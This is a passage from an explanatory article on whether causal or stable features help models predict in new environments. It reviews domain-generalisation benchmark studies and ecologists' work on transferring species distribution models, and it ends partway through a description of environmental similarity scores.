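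Its average accuracy across nine states was 69.8%, compared with 69.2% for education alone and 68.8% for all three features used directly. The differences are small, and using all three directly was the most accurate option in four of the nine states, including California and New York. Mazaheri and colleagues also picked the three features to make the effect of including or excluding each one easier to see. A model with dozens of features would have other evidence to use when commuting habits changed, so both the harm from the ambiguous proxies and the benefit of splitting them could be smaller.

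## What experiments show about causal and non-causal features

The farm, hospital and two-signal examples each started with a known diagram. With real data, nobody knows the full diagram or how large the next shift will be. Researchers have therefore trained many models in some environments and tested them in others to see whether relying only on causal or stable features improves performance in the new environments. It mostly has not, and they disagree about why.

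### Early benchmark results

Domain generalisation means training a model in some environments so that it predicts well in another it has no training data from. By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods for this, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used a testbed called DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of the specialised methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

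*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reported that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data (in distribution) also tended to have higher accuracy in new environments (out of distribution). The pattern held for satellite images, wildlife photographs and variants of ImageNet. Many researchers took it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, because if shortcuts often failed in new environments, the models that exploited them best should have done worse there.

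Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found exceptions in which models that were more accurate in distribution were less accurate out of distribution. These occurred on the Camelyon17 tissue images and on four of five other datasets.

### Sixteen tasks with real shifts

While DomainBed compares training methods, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) compares sets of features. It uses tables of data about people, where most columns have a plain meaning and an expert can say which ones are causes.

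Fourteen of their 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks came from TableShift, a benchmark by Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt. TableShift had already shown that no specialised method consistently beat ordinary training on tabular data, the same result DomainBed had found for images.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects it. Arguably causal features also include those that might affect the outcome and those that both affect it and are affected by it. An anti-causal feature is an effect of the outcome. Of the 25 features for diabetes, four were classed as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis can change how people live. High blood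 pressure and strokes were among the six anti-causal features.

| Task | Held-out environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each feature set, they trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 if the task had at least two training environments, and tried 50 settings of each. The models included boosted decision trees, neural networks, methods designed for robustness, and causal methods such as invariant risk minimisation. They chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, because an analyst would only have data from those environments.

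Predictors that used all features had the best accuracy, within statistical error, in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new environment. Predictors that used the arguably causal features were also more accurate than those that used only the smaller set of causal features in all 16 tasks.

Part of this result reflects how little the causal sets contained. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models that used them did little more than predict the more common answer every time. These models lost less accuracy than the all-features predictor in the new environment on only one task, predicting death in hospital. In that task they predicted the same outcome for every patient, so they used no correlation that could fail to hold there.

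The arguably causal set provides a fairer comparison. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the predictor using this set and the one using all features had statistically indistinguishable losses of accuracy between environments. The extra features therefore improved accuracy without making it noticeably less stable across environments.

Nastl and Hardt could identify anti-causal features in five tasks. Used alone, these features did no better in distribution than a constant guess, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out of distribution. Yet adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks.

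This can happen because accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the 50% line. Suppose 10% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure triples the odds. High blood pressure alone raises the probability from 10% to 25%, so the prediction is still "no diabetes". If other features have already raised the probability to 30%, high blood pressure raises it to 56%, and the prediction changes to "diabetes".

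In the eight tasks with enough training environments to run the special causal methods, none of them beat an ordinary model that used the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to infer causes from the data seldom returned any. Invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm identified the number of weeks a person had worked as a cause of unemployment, and a third, in a trial on 1,000 records, identified being born in South Dakota as the only cause.

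Nastl and Hardt also tested whether one bad feature could go unnoticed among many good ones. They drew 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks, and in 13 of the tasks no subset was significantly better than the full set. They tested only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets, since even the 23 income features have about 8 million.

The exception was ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Accuracy at new schools rose when the model's inputs left out the skill that the question tested. This was the one feature worth removing, and it is causal, since the skill affects whether a student gets the answer right. The mix of skills differed greatly between schools, and the training data may have had too few examples of the skills that were common at the new ones.

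Nastl and Hardt write that "our findings don't contradict the theory". They think tables like these seldom meet its assumptions, and that anyone who recommends causal methods should produce real datasets where those methods do better. They also suggest why using all the features works so well. If environments differ only in how common each combination of features is, the same classifier is best in all of them, and modern methods come close to it when there are few features and plenty of data.

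### Whether the causal features were stable

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal predictors had underperformed most. They examined how much each feature's relationship with the outcome changed between environments. Several of the largest changes were in features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal, such as race and place of birth in the income task. For many non-causal features, the relationship hardly changed.

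A complete set of causal parents should not behave like this if the outcome's mechanism stays the same. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the features were sorted wrongly or there were unmeasured causes, like the soil on the farms. On that reading, the experiments did not test the theorem about causal parents, which is close to what Nastl and Hardt say themselves. The experiments did test the advice an analyst might take from the theorem, which is to ask an expert which features are causes and drop the rest, and that advice failed on these tables.

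Nastl and Hardt say social scientists would not have expected relying on causal features to work in new settings. Even a real cause can have a different effect somewhere else. For example, smaller classes may improve students' results in Tennessee but do much less in California.

To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated data from the equation

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

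Here x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. The predictor that used all features had lower error than the causal-only predictor when s was also 1 in the test data, but higher error when s was −1.

They tried no values in between, but the point where the better predictor changes can be calculated. Suppose the noise has variance 1 and r has mean zero and is independent of x, and let V be the variance of b·r. The mean squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)²V for the all-features predictor and 1 + s²V for the one that uses only x. The first is smaller whenever s is above one half, so including the non-causal features reduces error until they have lost half their strength.

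The simulation is weaker evidence about causation than it seems. The features x and r enter the equation in the same way, and r is non-causal only because the setup defines it that way. If s multiplied ax instead, dropping the "causal" feature would be safer once s fell below one half.

### What unnecessary features cost

A model can have too many features even when nothing shifts, and *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm this does. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its parents, its children (the variables it directly affects) and the children's other parents. Under standard assumptions, it is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. In the aspirin example, the boundary of lung cancer is smoking, chest pain and aspirin, the same set that passed the stability test once the data included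 smoking.

With unlimited data, a model that uses every feature predicts just as well as one that uses only the boundary. With limited data, it has to estimate coefficients that should be zero, and it gets them slightly wrong. For least squares with p features and n examples, in a linear model with normally distributed variables, this adds

σ²p / (n − p − 1)

to the mean squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With 1,000 examples, 400 features add 0.67σ² and a boundary of 40 features adds only 0.04σ².

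Wan and colleagues generated 3,450 artificial tasks, each with 40 to 1,000 features and 1,000 examples. They gave six kinds of model either all the features or only the true boundary. Using only the boundary lowered the typical prediction error by 35% for ridge regression and by 12% for TabPFN, a network pretrained on artificial tables. The reduction was only 4% for boosted trees and 2% for the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, because these two methods already ignore most useless features.

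In practice, someone has to find the boundary first. The boundary helps most when there are more than about 200 features, but none of the three algorithms that Wan and colleagues tried could handle that many, and at least one ran out of computing time by 100. The best one improved ridge regression in 99% of tasks with 200 features, but TabPFN in only 37%.

The algorithms also tended to leave out features that belonged in the boundary. This is worse than including redundant features, because more data reduces the harm from a redundant feature but not from a missing one. A causal-only predictor has the same problem by design whenever it excludes an informative effect of the outcome.

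These results help explain the findings on the 16 tasks. The income task had nearly a million training examples and only 23 features, so by the formula the redundant features barely hurt performance. The results do not show whether proxies are safe, because Wan and colleagues used the same causal diagram for training and testing, so no relationship between variables changed.

### Benchmarks in which no shortcut fails

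Perhaps the all-features predictors won because the benchmarks didn't test their reliance on spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, make this argument about the standard benchmarks. In a misspecified benchmark, a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well in the test environment, so the benchmark doesn't measure robustness to spurious features.

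*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024) describes a shift that tests whether a model relies on spurious features. The spurious correlation must either reverse in the new environment or become weak enough compared with the noise.

A small example shows what "weak enough" can mean. Let the label Y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. A stable feature Z equals Y plus normal noise of variance 1, and a spurious feature S equals mY plus independent normal noise of variance v. In training, m and v are both 1, and the best classifier outputs the sign of Z + S. In a new environment, its accuracy is Φ((1 + m)/√(1 + v)), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A classifier that uses only Z has accuracy Φ(1), or 84%, everywhere. The new environment therefore exposes the shortcut only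 if

1 + m < √(1 + v)

| Signal m | Noise variance v | Accuracy with the shortcut | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 92% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 89% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% | 84% |
| 1 | 8 | 75% | 84% |
| −1 | 1 | 50% | 84% |

In a benchmark built around the second row, the shortcut would shift, but ordinary training would still outperform the stable classifier. The stable classifier does better only if the correlation falls below 0.41 of its original strength or the noise variance more than triples.

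Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and report that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. In the example, it disappears among models that differ only in how much weight they give S. Under a full reversal, models that give S more weight are more accurate in training and less accurate in the new environment.

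Models that differ in how well they extract the stable feature can keep the same ranking when the spurious correlation reverses. Suppose a better network extracts the stable feature, Z, with a noise variance of 0.25 instead of 1, and also combines the two signals in the best way for the training data. Its accuracy falls from 99% to 91% under the reversal, while the weaker network's falls from 92% to 50%. The better network in training is still better after the reversal, even though both would then do better without the shortcut. A positive correlation between models' accuracy before and after the reversal is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark is harmless.

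Most of the leading datasets that Salaudeen and colleagues audited still showed accuracy on the line, and only a few were well specified. Colored MNIST is well specified by design, because the correlation between colour and label reverses at test time. Ye and colleagues (2022) had pointed out in *OoD-Bench* that most earlier research used datasets dominated by a different kind of shift. The audit also found spurious correlations in a text dataset, Civil Comments, which contains two million public comments, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). For future benchmarks, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural upheavals such as a pandemic.

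### What an average can hide

A benchmark can also contain a harmful shift that affects only some of its examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models in the training environments, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out data from there.
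2. Record which examples from the new environment each model gets right.
3. Give every one of those examples a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights to make the correlation between the models' accuracy in training and their weighted accuracy in the new environment as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight near a chosen subset size.
4. Check the correlation using models that played no part in choosing the subset.

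The table gives the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, which they treat as a clear inverse relationship.

| Dataset | Test examples | Size of subset | Share of test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
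| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole test set and −0.60 on the subset. For the camera traps, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000 images. That subset included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the excluded images included centred bobcats in daylight.

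Because the method searches for negative correlations, finding some is not surprising in itself. But random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the negative correlation remained, though weaker, when the models used for selection and for checking came from different families of network. Mislabeled images might also produce a negative correlation, because a good model would contradict their labels. But these images should be among the ones that models most often get "wrong", and the correlation for that group was close to zero.

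A correlation does not measure how much accuracy is lost. On the X-rays, the subset makes up 77% of the images, yet accuracy over the whole set still rises with accuracy in training. Accuracy on the other 23% must therefore rise more than three times as fast as accuracy on the subset falls, so the fall is probably gradual.

It is also unclear what the selected examples have in common. The X-ray subset had slightly more patients in a category of lung-lining abnormalities (68%, against 61% overall). Salaudeen and colleagues had AI models describe the selected photographs, but the descriptions were inconsistent. The published abstract says that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of averaging, which is more cautious than the preprint's "is often".

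### What is still in dispute

Neither side claims that shortcuts always fail or never fail. One open question is how often real deployments break a proxy badly enough to matter. In the example with Z and S, using the shortcut raises accuracy by 8 percentage points when its correlation with the label holds and lowers it by 34 when the correlation reverses. If those were the only two possibilities, keeping the shortcut would give higher average accuracy if the correlation reversed in fewer than about 19% of deployments.

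The 16 tasks are only weak evidence of how often deployments break the proxies. Even if they were a random sample of deployments and none of them broke the proxies, the true rate could be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. They are not a random sample, because four come from the same American census survey and the researchers who assembled the tasks used the data and divisions that were available.

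Benchmarks chosen because shortcuts fail in them show which methods cope with failure, but not how often shortcuts fail, since they leave out the cases where nothing went wrong. Failures also happen outside simulations. Nastl and Hardt describe a study by Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. Accuracy dropped sharply when the hospital changed its records system in 2008. It dropped much less when experts had first grouped the raw entries by the physiological quantity they measured.

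The other disagreement is about whether average accuracy is the right measure. Stanford HAI gives the example of a model that learned to detect a collapsed lung from the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and 80 of those patients already have a tube. A model that detects only the tube finds those 80, misses the 20 without one and raises no false alarms, so its accuracy is 98%. A model that relies on the lung itself might find 85 of the 100 and raise false alarms for 5% of the other 900, for an accuracy of 94%.

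The tube is the better feature by average accuracy, and it might work equally well at every hospital. But the 20 patients it misses have not been treated yet, and a diagnosis matters most for them. The second model would find about 17 of them. Counting untreated patients as a separate environment reveals the harm, because the tube model misses every collapsed lung in that group.

This requires someone to know which patients to count separately. In the tube example, a doctor could identify them. OODSelect can search for such subsets without that knowledge, and MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* suggests that a hospital could use the subsets OODSelect finds to improve a model for its own patients. However, the search needs labelled data from the new environment and up to 4,200 trained models for a single dataset.

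## How ecologists choose habitat predictors that will transfer

Conservation agencies often need to know which unsurveyed places a species could live in. Ecologists predict this with species distribution models, which relate records of where a species occurs to climate, terrain and land cover. Most of these predictors are proxies, so ecologists, like the analysts of hospital and income data, have to judge which ones will still work elsewhere.

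A typical model takes four steps:

1. Divide a region into squares, and note in which of them surveyors found the species. If the only records come from museums, which list presences but no absences, a sample of other squares stands in for the absences.
2. Look up each square's predictors on maps or in satellite images.
3. Fit a model. A common choice is logistic regression, for example log(p/(1 − p)) = a + bT + cT², where p is the probability that the species is present and T is temperature. If c is negative, p peaks at some temperature and falls away on both sides.
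4. Apply the fitted model to another region, or to a forecast of the future climate.

The last step can be very valuable. Yates, Bouchet and colleagues report in *Outstanding Challenges in the Transferability of Ecological Models* (2018) that transferred models predicted the zebra mussel's spread to the Great Lakes region five years before anyone discovered it there. Nobody acted on the prediction, and the mussel now costs the region between $20 million and $100 million a year.

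### Elevation and what it stands for

*Species distribution models and ecological theory* (Austin, 2007) distinguishes three kinds of predictor. A resource is something the organism consumes, such as nitrogen for a plant or prey for a carnivore. A direct predictor, such as temperature, affects the organism's body without being consumed. An indirect predictor, such as elevation or latitude, matters only through its correlation with resources and direct predictors, and that correlation differs from place to place.

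Suppose a plant grows only where the mean annual temperature is between 6 and 9 °C, and temperature falls by 6 °C for every 1,000 metres of elevation. In a mountain range where it is 18 °C at sea level, the plant grows between 1,500 and 2,000 metres. A model fitted to data from this range, using only elevation, will predict well in every valley there. In a range closer to the pole, where it is 12 °C at sea level, the plant grows between 500 and 1,000 metres. The model still predicts 1,500 to 2,000 metres, where the temperature is between 0 and 3 °C, so it misses every place where the plant grows.

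Elevation affects the plant through temperature, so it is an indirect cause rather than a causal parent, and not strictly a spurious feature. An indirect cause can still fail as badly as a feature with no causal role if a link between it and the outcome differs in the new place.

Ecologists still have good reasons to use elevation. Weather stations are sparse in mountains, while elevation maps cover every slope. Within one mountain range, elevation may predict a hillside's temperature better than a thermometer in the next valley.

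Directness is also a matter of degree. Rainfall affects plants directly, but Austin points out that plants depend on the water at their root hairs, which is also affected by soil, run-off and evaporation. Ecologists can sometimes calculate a more direct predictor from an indirect one. For example, they can use trigonometry to convert a hillside's slope and aspect (the direction it faces) into the sunlight it receives. Austin cites earlier work on eucalypts in which replacing slope and aspect with estimates from a water-balance model significantly improved the fit. When the link between a proxy and a direct predictor is known, converting the proxy is better than dropping it.

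Ecological theory also suggests what shape the response to a direct predictor or a resource should have, so ecologists can check fitted curves against it. A plant's abundance should rise with soil nutrients and then level off, and its growth should peak at some temperature. A fitted curve with a different shape may be unreliable. In one case, a curve that fitted most of the data well also predicted a lowland tree above the tree line. Ecologists can't check elevation this way, because theory doesn't suggest a shape for its curve.

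Ecologists often can't tell from the data alone which predictor affects a species directly. Growing degree-days, a measure of how much warmth accumulates over a year, has a better physiological justification than mean annual temperature. But at 98 weather stations in New South Wales, a simple curve based on mean temperature accounted for 98.9% of the variation in degree-days. A model trained there would do about equally well with either, and the choice would matter only in a region where the relationship between the two was different. Austin found that ecologists seldom discuss this choice. Of 20 recent papers, only five explicitly considered or asserted their predictors' relevance to the species.

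### When the same habitat means something different

Even a model with direct predictors relies on stationarity, the assumption that a species has the same relation to its habitat everywhere. In *Factors influencing transferability in species distribution models*, Rousseau and Betts (2022) recommend models that allow for this relation to vary from place to place.

A habitat model can transfer poorly because it leaves out a competitor or predator. Ecologists distinguish a species' fundamental niche, the conditions in which it could maintain a population without interference from other species, from its realised niche, the part it occupies. Survey records show only the realised niche. If a competitor keeps a tree out of warm valleys, the model will treat cold as a requirement and will be wrong in any region without the competitor. Austin describes a study of New Zealand forests, based on 14,540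 plots, in which adding the density of the dominant southern beeches improved models of other trees. The beeches' effect also varied with temperature and site dryness, so a single correction for competition would not have been enough.

Local adaptation can also make a model transfer poorly. Populations in different parts of a species' range can evolve different tolerances, and a model fitted to all of them may describe none of them well. Invasive species can also adapt after they arrive, or interbreed with populations from other parts of their native range.

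Stationarity can also fail when the animals themselves are the same everywhere, because their use of a habitat depends on how much of it there is. Ecologists call this a functional response. Suppose a deer spends a quarter of its time sheltering in woodland, however much woodland its surroundings contain. If woodland covers a share a of the landscape, the deer's use of a hectare of woodland, relative to a hectare of open ground, is

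(0.25/a) / (0.75/(1 − a)) = (1 − a)/(3a)

This ratio is 3 where woodland covers 10% of the land, so a model would show that deer prefer woodland. The ratio falls to one third where woodland covers 50%, and the same deer appear to avoid it.

The remedy is to include the amount of woodland in the landscape as a predictor and let the effect of woodland depend on it. According to Yates and colleagues, such models transfer better. The models resemble Zuo and Wang's contextual predictor and presumably share its weakness in landscapes unlike any in the training data.

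Some apparent failures of stationarity come from the model. Suppose a bird's abundance at a temperature of T °C is 100 − (T − 15)² wherever that is positive, so it peaks at 15 °C. In a northern region with temperatures spread evenly from 5 to 11 °C, the best straight line rises by 14 birds per degree. In a southern region with temperatures spread evenly from 19 to 25 °C, it falls by 14 birds per degree, even though the bird responds to temperature in the same way in both regions. The northern line also predicts 216 birds at 20 °C, where there are really 75. A change in a feature's coefficient between environments is therefore weak evidence that anything about the species has changed.

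In *Transferring Biodiversity Models for Conservation* (2018), Sequeira, Bouchet and colleagues write that modellers also often overlook the assumption that a species has already reached all the places that suit it. A recent invader has not, so when a model predicts it in a valley where it is absent, the valley may be unsuitable or the species may not have arrived yet.

### Ecological traps

Animals use proxies too. Mayflies lay their eggs in water, where their young live, and find it by the polarised light its surface reflects. Dry asphalt polarises light in a similar way, so mayflies also lay eggs on roads, where the eggs die. Ecologists call it an ecological trap when animals follow a cue that used to mark good habitat but no longer does.

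Whether polarised light is a safe predictor depends on the outcome being predicted. Suppose a valley has 100 strongly polarising surfaces, all of them water, and 80% of the eggs laid on them hatch. A new road adds 60 asphalt surfaces, where no eggs hatch, and mayflies lay equally often on all 160. A model that uses polarised light to predict where mayflies lay eggs is as accurate as before. A model that uses it to predict hatching still gives 80%, but the true rate has fallen to 50%.

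Most distribution models predict presence, so they cannot detect an ecological trap, where animals gather but fail to breed. Such a site looks like good habitat in the data, and a model that predicts presence there will test as accurate. Crowding can cause a milder version of this problem by pushing animals into poor habitat. A conservation agency that wants to protect good habitat therefore needs records of survival or breeding from at least some sites, because presence is only a proxy for habitat quality.

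### What happened when ecologists moved their models

Ecologists usually test a model by fitting it to a random part of the records and predicting the rest. This test is too easy, because most held-out map squares have neighbours in the training data with similar surroundings and the same species. A model can pass by using any predictor that varies smoothly across the map to learn which parts are occupied. *Paintings predict the distribution of species* (2018) gives an extreme example, using actual paintings in place of environmental maps.

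Regos, Gagne and colleagues (2019) compared the easy test with harder ones in *Effects of species traits and environmental predictors on performance and transferability*. They modelled 27 bird species in a mountain park in north-western Spain, using counts made at 344 points in 2000. Some models used climate, some used land cover, some used satellite measurements of when and how much the vegetation grew, and others combined these sources. The scores measure how well a model ranks occupied points above unoccupied ones, and random guessing gives 0.5.

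| Test data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random held-out points, 2000 | 0.923 |
| 204 of the same points, 2010 | 0.615 |
| 384 points from a separate survey, 2010 | 0.601 |

For more than three quarters of the species, the predictions for 2010 scored below 0.7, the usual minimum for an acceptable model. Combining climate, land cover and vegetation growth improved the predictions in both years, but the scores for 2010 stayed low.

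Fires, abandoned farmland and different rainfall had changed the park in the meantime, which could explain the drop. But the original score may also have been too high, because the held-out points came from the same survey as the training points. Without a separate survey from 2000, we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

Invasive species provide a better test of transfer in space, because researchers can fit a model on a plant's native continent and check its predictions on another. Petitpierre, Broennimann and colleagues did this in *Selecting predictors to maximize the transferability of species distribution models* (2017) for 50 plants that had spread between Eurasia and North America, 38 of which had also reached Australia. They compared ten strategies for choosing among 27 climate variables. They evaluated the models using sensitivity, the share of known occurrences that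 a model predicts, and the Boyce index, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether occurrences become more common as predicted suitability rises.

Using all 27 variables gave the highest sensitivity on the native continent, but two other strategies transferred best between Eurasia and North America. One used a standard set of variables with known effects on plants, with an average sensitivity of 0.76. The other used principal component analysis to compress all 27 variables into two weighted sums, roughly one for moisture and one for heat, with a sensitivity of 0.83. Both had an average Boyce index of 0.81. Accuracy on the native continent had a weak or negative correlation with accuracy on the other continent.

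The success of the standard set supports Austin's advice to use direct predictors, but that of the two weighted sums does not, since they mix direct and indirect variables without regard to physiology. The sums probably worked because a model with two inputs can fit few accidental patterns, and because they were calculated from the climates of all the continents together. Petitpierre and colleagues warn that the sums could fail if the correlations between the climate variables change, as they may in a warmer world, and prefer the standard set for forecasts where this could happen.

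They also searched more than 2,000 combinations of variables for each plant, and for 45 of the 50 plants they found one that transferred well. For most plants, the best combination was a random set of eight variables. Transferable models therefore exist, but the search doesn't show that anyone could have found them in advance, because it chose the best combination using the plant's distribution on the invaded continents, which an agency trying to predict an invasion wouldn't have.

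Results for other invasive species are mostly worse. Liu, Wolter and colleagues (2020), in *Species distribution models have limited spatial transferability for invasive species*, combined 65 studies of 235 species and converted their accuracy measures to a scale from 0 to 10. Models scored 9.39 on average in the native range and 6.64 in the invaded range. Guessing would score 5 on the most common measures, so the models lost more than half their advantage over guessing. In the invaded range, group averages ran from 4.79 for aquatic species to 7.33 for birds and mammals.

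Models transferred better when they had fewer predictors and more records. Regos and colleagues found that combining several kinds of predictor helped, but they limited each model to at most three inputs, so the two findings are consistent. A model that scored one point higher in the region where it was trained scored only about a third of a point higher in a new region. Plants were the only individual group of species to show a clear relationship between the two scores.

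One drawback of using invasions as a test is that a new continent differs in much more than climate. It has other competitors, and the invader has had less time to spread there. Rousseau and Betts avoided part of this problem by testing models within the native ranges of 129 North American birds. They divided each bird's range into hexagons of about 106,000 square kilometres, fitted a model of the bird's abundance in each hexagon, and used it to predict abundance in all the others. They also tested each model within its own hexagon, and made that test harder by holding out whole blocks of land instead of random points.

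For the 109 birds whose models worked reasonably well in the hexagon where they were fitted, the correlation between predicted and observed abundance was 43% lower on average in other hexagons. Models transferred worse for birds that were short-lived, widespread or living in flat country. Steep terrain makes elevation a tempting proxy for temperature, but it probably also helps models transfer, because a single mountainous hexagon contains many of the climates found across the bird's whole range.

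Rousseau and Betts then looked for the best explanation of the losses in 96 of the species. For 54% of them, it was a difference in conditions such as vegetation or temperature, and for 28% it was distance. Whether a hexagon was in the core of the range or at its edge was the best explanation for only 5%. They tested each explanation separately and acknowledge that differences in conditions are hard to distinguish from real differences in how the birds respond.

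### Twelve open questions

In 2018, Yates and colleagues asked 50 experts what ecologists most needed to learn about transferring models, and condensed the answers into twelve questions. Six fundamental questions are about how far a model can extrapolate and how transferability depends on the species, the quality of the data, the sampling design, the model's complexity, and whether the model predicts presence or abundance. The other six are technical questions about how to measure transferability and how to handle unfamiliar conditions, changing relationships, the choice of algorithm, uncertainty and transfers through time.

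Later studies partly answer some of these questions. How well a model transfers depends on the type of species and its range, and simpler models tend to transfer better. The choice of algorithm seems to matter less, since Liu and colleagues found no advantage in averaging several algorithms or in using Maxent, the most popular one. Yates and colleagues had concluded that differences in environment matter more than distance when a model extrapolates. The results for North American birds mostly agree, although distance was the better explanation for some species.

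The experts gave the highest priority to measuring transferability, which is still hard to do from published work. Sequeira and colleagues counted at least 17 measures in use. Liu and colleagues could compare studies only by rescaling and averaging such measures, which hides much of the difference between a model that misses occurrences and one that predicts a species where it is absent.

Yates and colleagues also recommend building models on well-understood mechanisms, such as the temperatures at which an animal can survive. This extends Austin's preference for direct predictors, but there is little evidence for it. The necessary physiological data exist for few species, and a few comparisons found that mechanistic models did no better than ordinary ones. A mechanism measured in one population can differ in another, so these models also depend on stationarity.

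### Which ecological judgements a diagram can express

Many of these judgements amount to deciding where to place a selection node, the square marking a mechanism that may differ between environments. The table shows where the square goes and what an ecologist could record to block its path to the outcome.

| Ecological judgement | Where the square goes | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| The same elevation is colder at a higher latitude | Temperature | Temperature |
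| A competitor lives in only one region | The competitor's density | The competitor's density |
| Deer use woodland differently where there is more of it | The amount of woodland | The amount of woodland |
| Asphalt now polarises light as water does | Polarised light | Whether the surface is water |
| The invader has not reached every valley | Arrival | Whether it has had the chance to arrive |
| Populations have adapted to local conditions | The outcome | Genetic lineage, as a new variable |

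Direct predictors help for the reason given in the first row. Temperature lies on the path from the square to the plant, so recording it blocks that path. But this works only for differences that act through temperature. If an unrecorded competitor also differs between regions, it has the same role as soil did on the farms, and an indirect predictor may be worth keeping because it carries information about the competitor.

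In the last row, the square points directly at the outcome, so nothing can block it. Adding genetic lineage to the diagram moves the square to lineage, provided each lineage responds the same way wherever it lives. An ecologist who knows the size of the difference can also correct for it, as with a changed cancer rate. Sequeira and colleagues give the example of a species whose probability of occurrence is always 20% lower in the new region.

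Ecologists also make judgements that have no counterpart in a diagram, such as the choice of scale. Austin notes that a model of plants in squares of 2,500 square kilometres, using only climate, can detect only the effects of climate, while competition between plants shows up in plots of a tenth of a hectare. A diagram's variables are taken as given, and it does not show how large the squares on the map should be. It also does not show the shape of a response, so it cannot rule out the curve that put a lowland tree above the tree line. Nothing in a diagram indicates how many predictors a given number of records can support.

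Most importantly, the diagram doesn't show whether the training data cover the conditions in the new region. Suppose two regions differ only in temperature, which affects a plant the same way in both. The diagram has no square on the plant, and temperature passes the stability test. But if the training region is never warmer than 12 °C, its records don't show how the plant responds at 20 °C, and the model's prediction there depends entirely on the shape of curve the ecologist chose.

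## Measuring how far a new setting lies from the training data

A plant model trained at sites no warmer than 12 °C will still return a prediction for a site at 20 °C, usually without warning that it is a guess. Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, give the example of a world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) that covers central Africa and north-east Asia, although the training data included no samples from either. A model's own uncertainty estimate may not reveal the problem. A random forest, for instance, averages the predictions of many decision trees. Beyond the last training point, each tree repeats its last value, so the spread among the trees stays the same however far away the new site is.

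Ecologists have therefore devised ways to measure novelty from the features alone, before anyone knows the outcomes at the new site.

### New values and new combinations

A model extrapolates when it predicts for conditions unlike those in its training data. Qiao, Feng and colleagues (2019) distinguish two forms of extrapolation in *An evaluation of transferability of ecological niche models*. A site may have a value outside the training range, such as a temperature higher than at any training site, or it may combine familiar values in a new way. If the warm training sites were all wet and the cool ones all dry, a warm, dry site is a new combination, even though its temperature and rainfall are each within the training range. New combinations are easier to overlook because checking each value against its training range doesn't reveal them.

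### The similarity surface

*The art of modelling range-shifting species* (Elith, Kearney and Phillips, 2010) introduced the multivariate environmental similarity surface (MESS), which compares a new site with the training data one feature at a time. Let p be a feature's value at the new site, min and max its lowest and highest training values, and f the percentage of training values below p.

| Position of p | Score |
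|---|---|
| f = 0 | 100 × (p − min)/(max − min) |
| f above 0 and up to 50 | 2f |
| f above 50 and below 100 | 2(100 − f) |
| f = 100 | 100 × (max − p)/(max − min) |

Suppose training temperatures run from 5 to 20 °C. A new site at 24 °C scores 100 × (20 − 24)/(20 − 5), or about −27. A site at the median training temperature scores 100, and a site warmer than 90% of the training sites scores 20. A site's overall score is the lowest of its feature scores, so a single value outside the training range makes it negative. A second map shows which feature had that lowest score.

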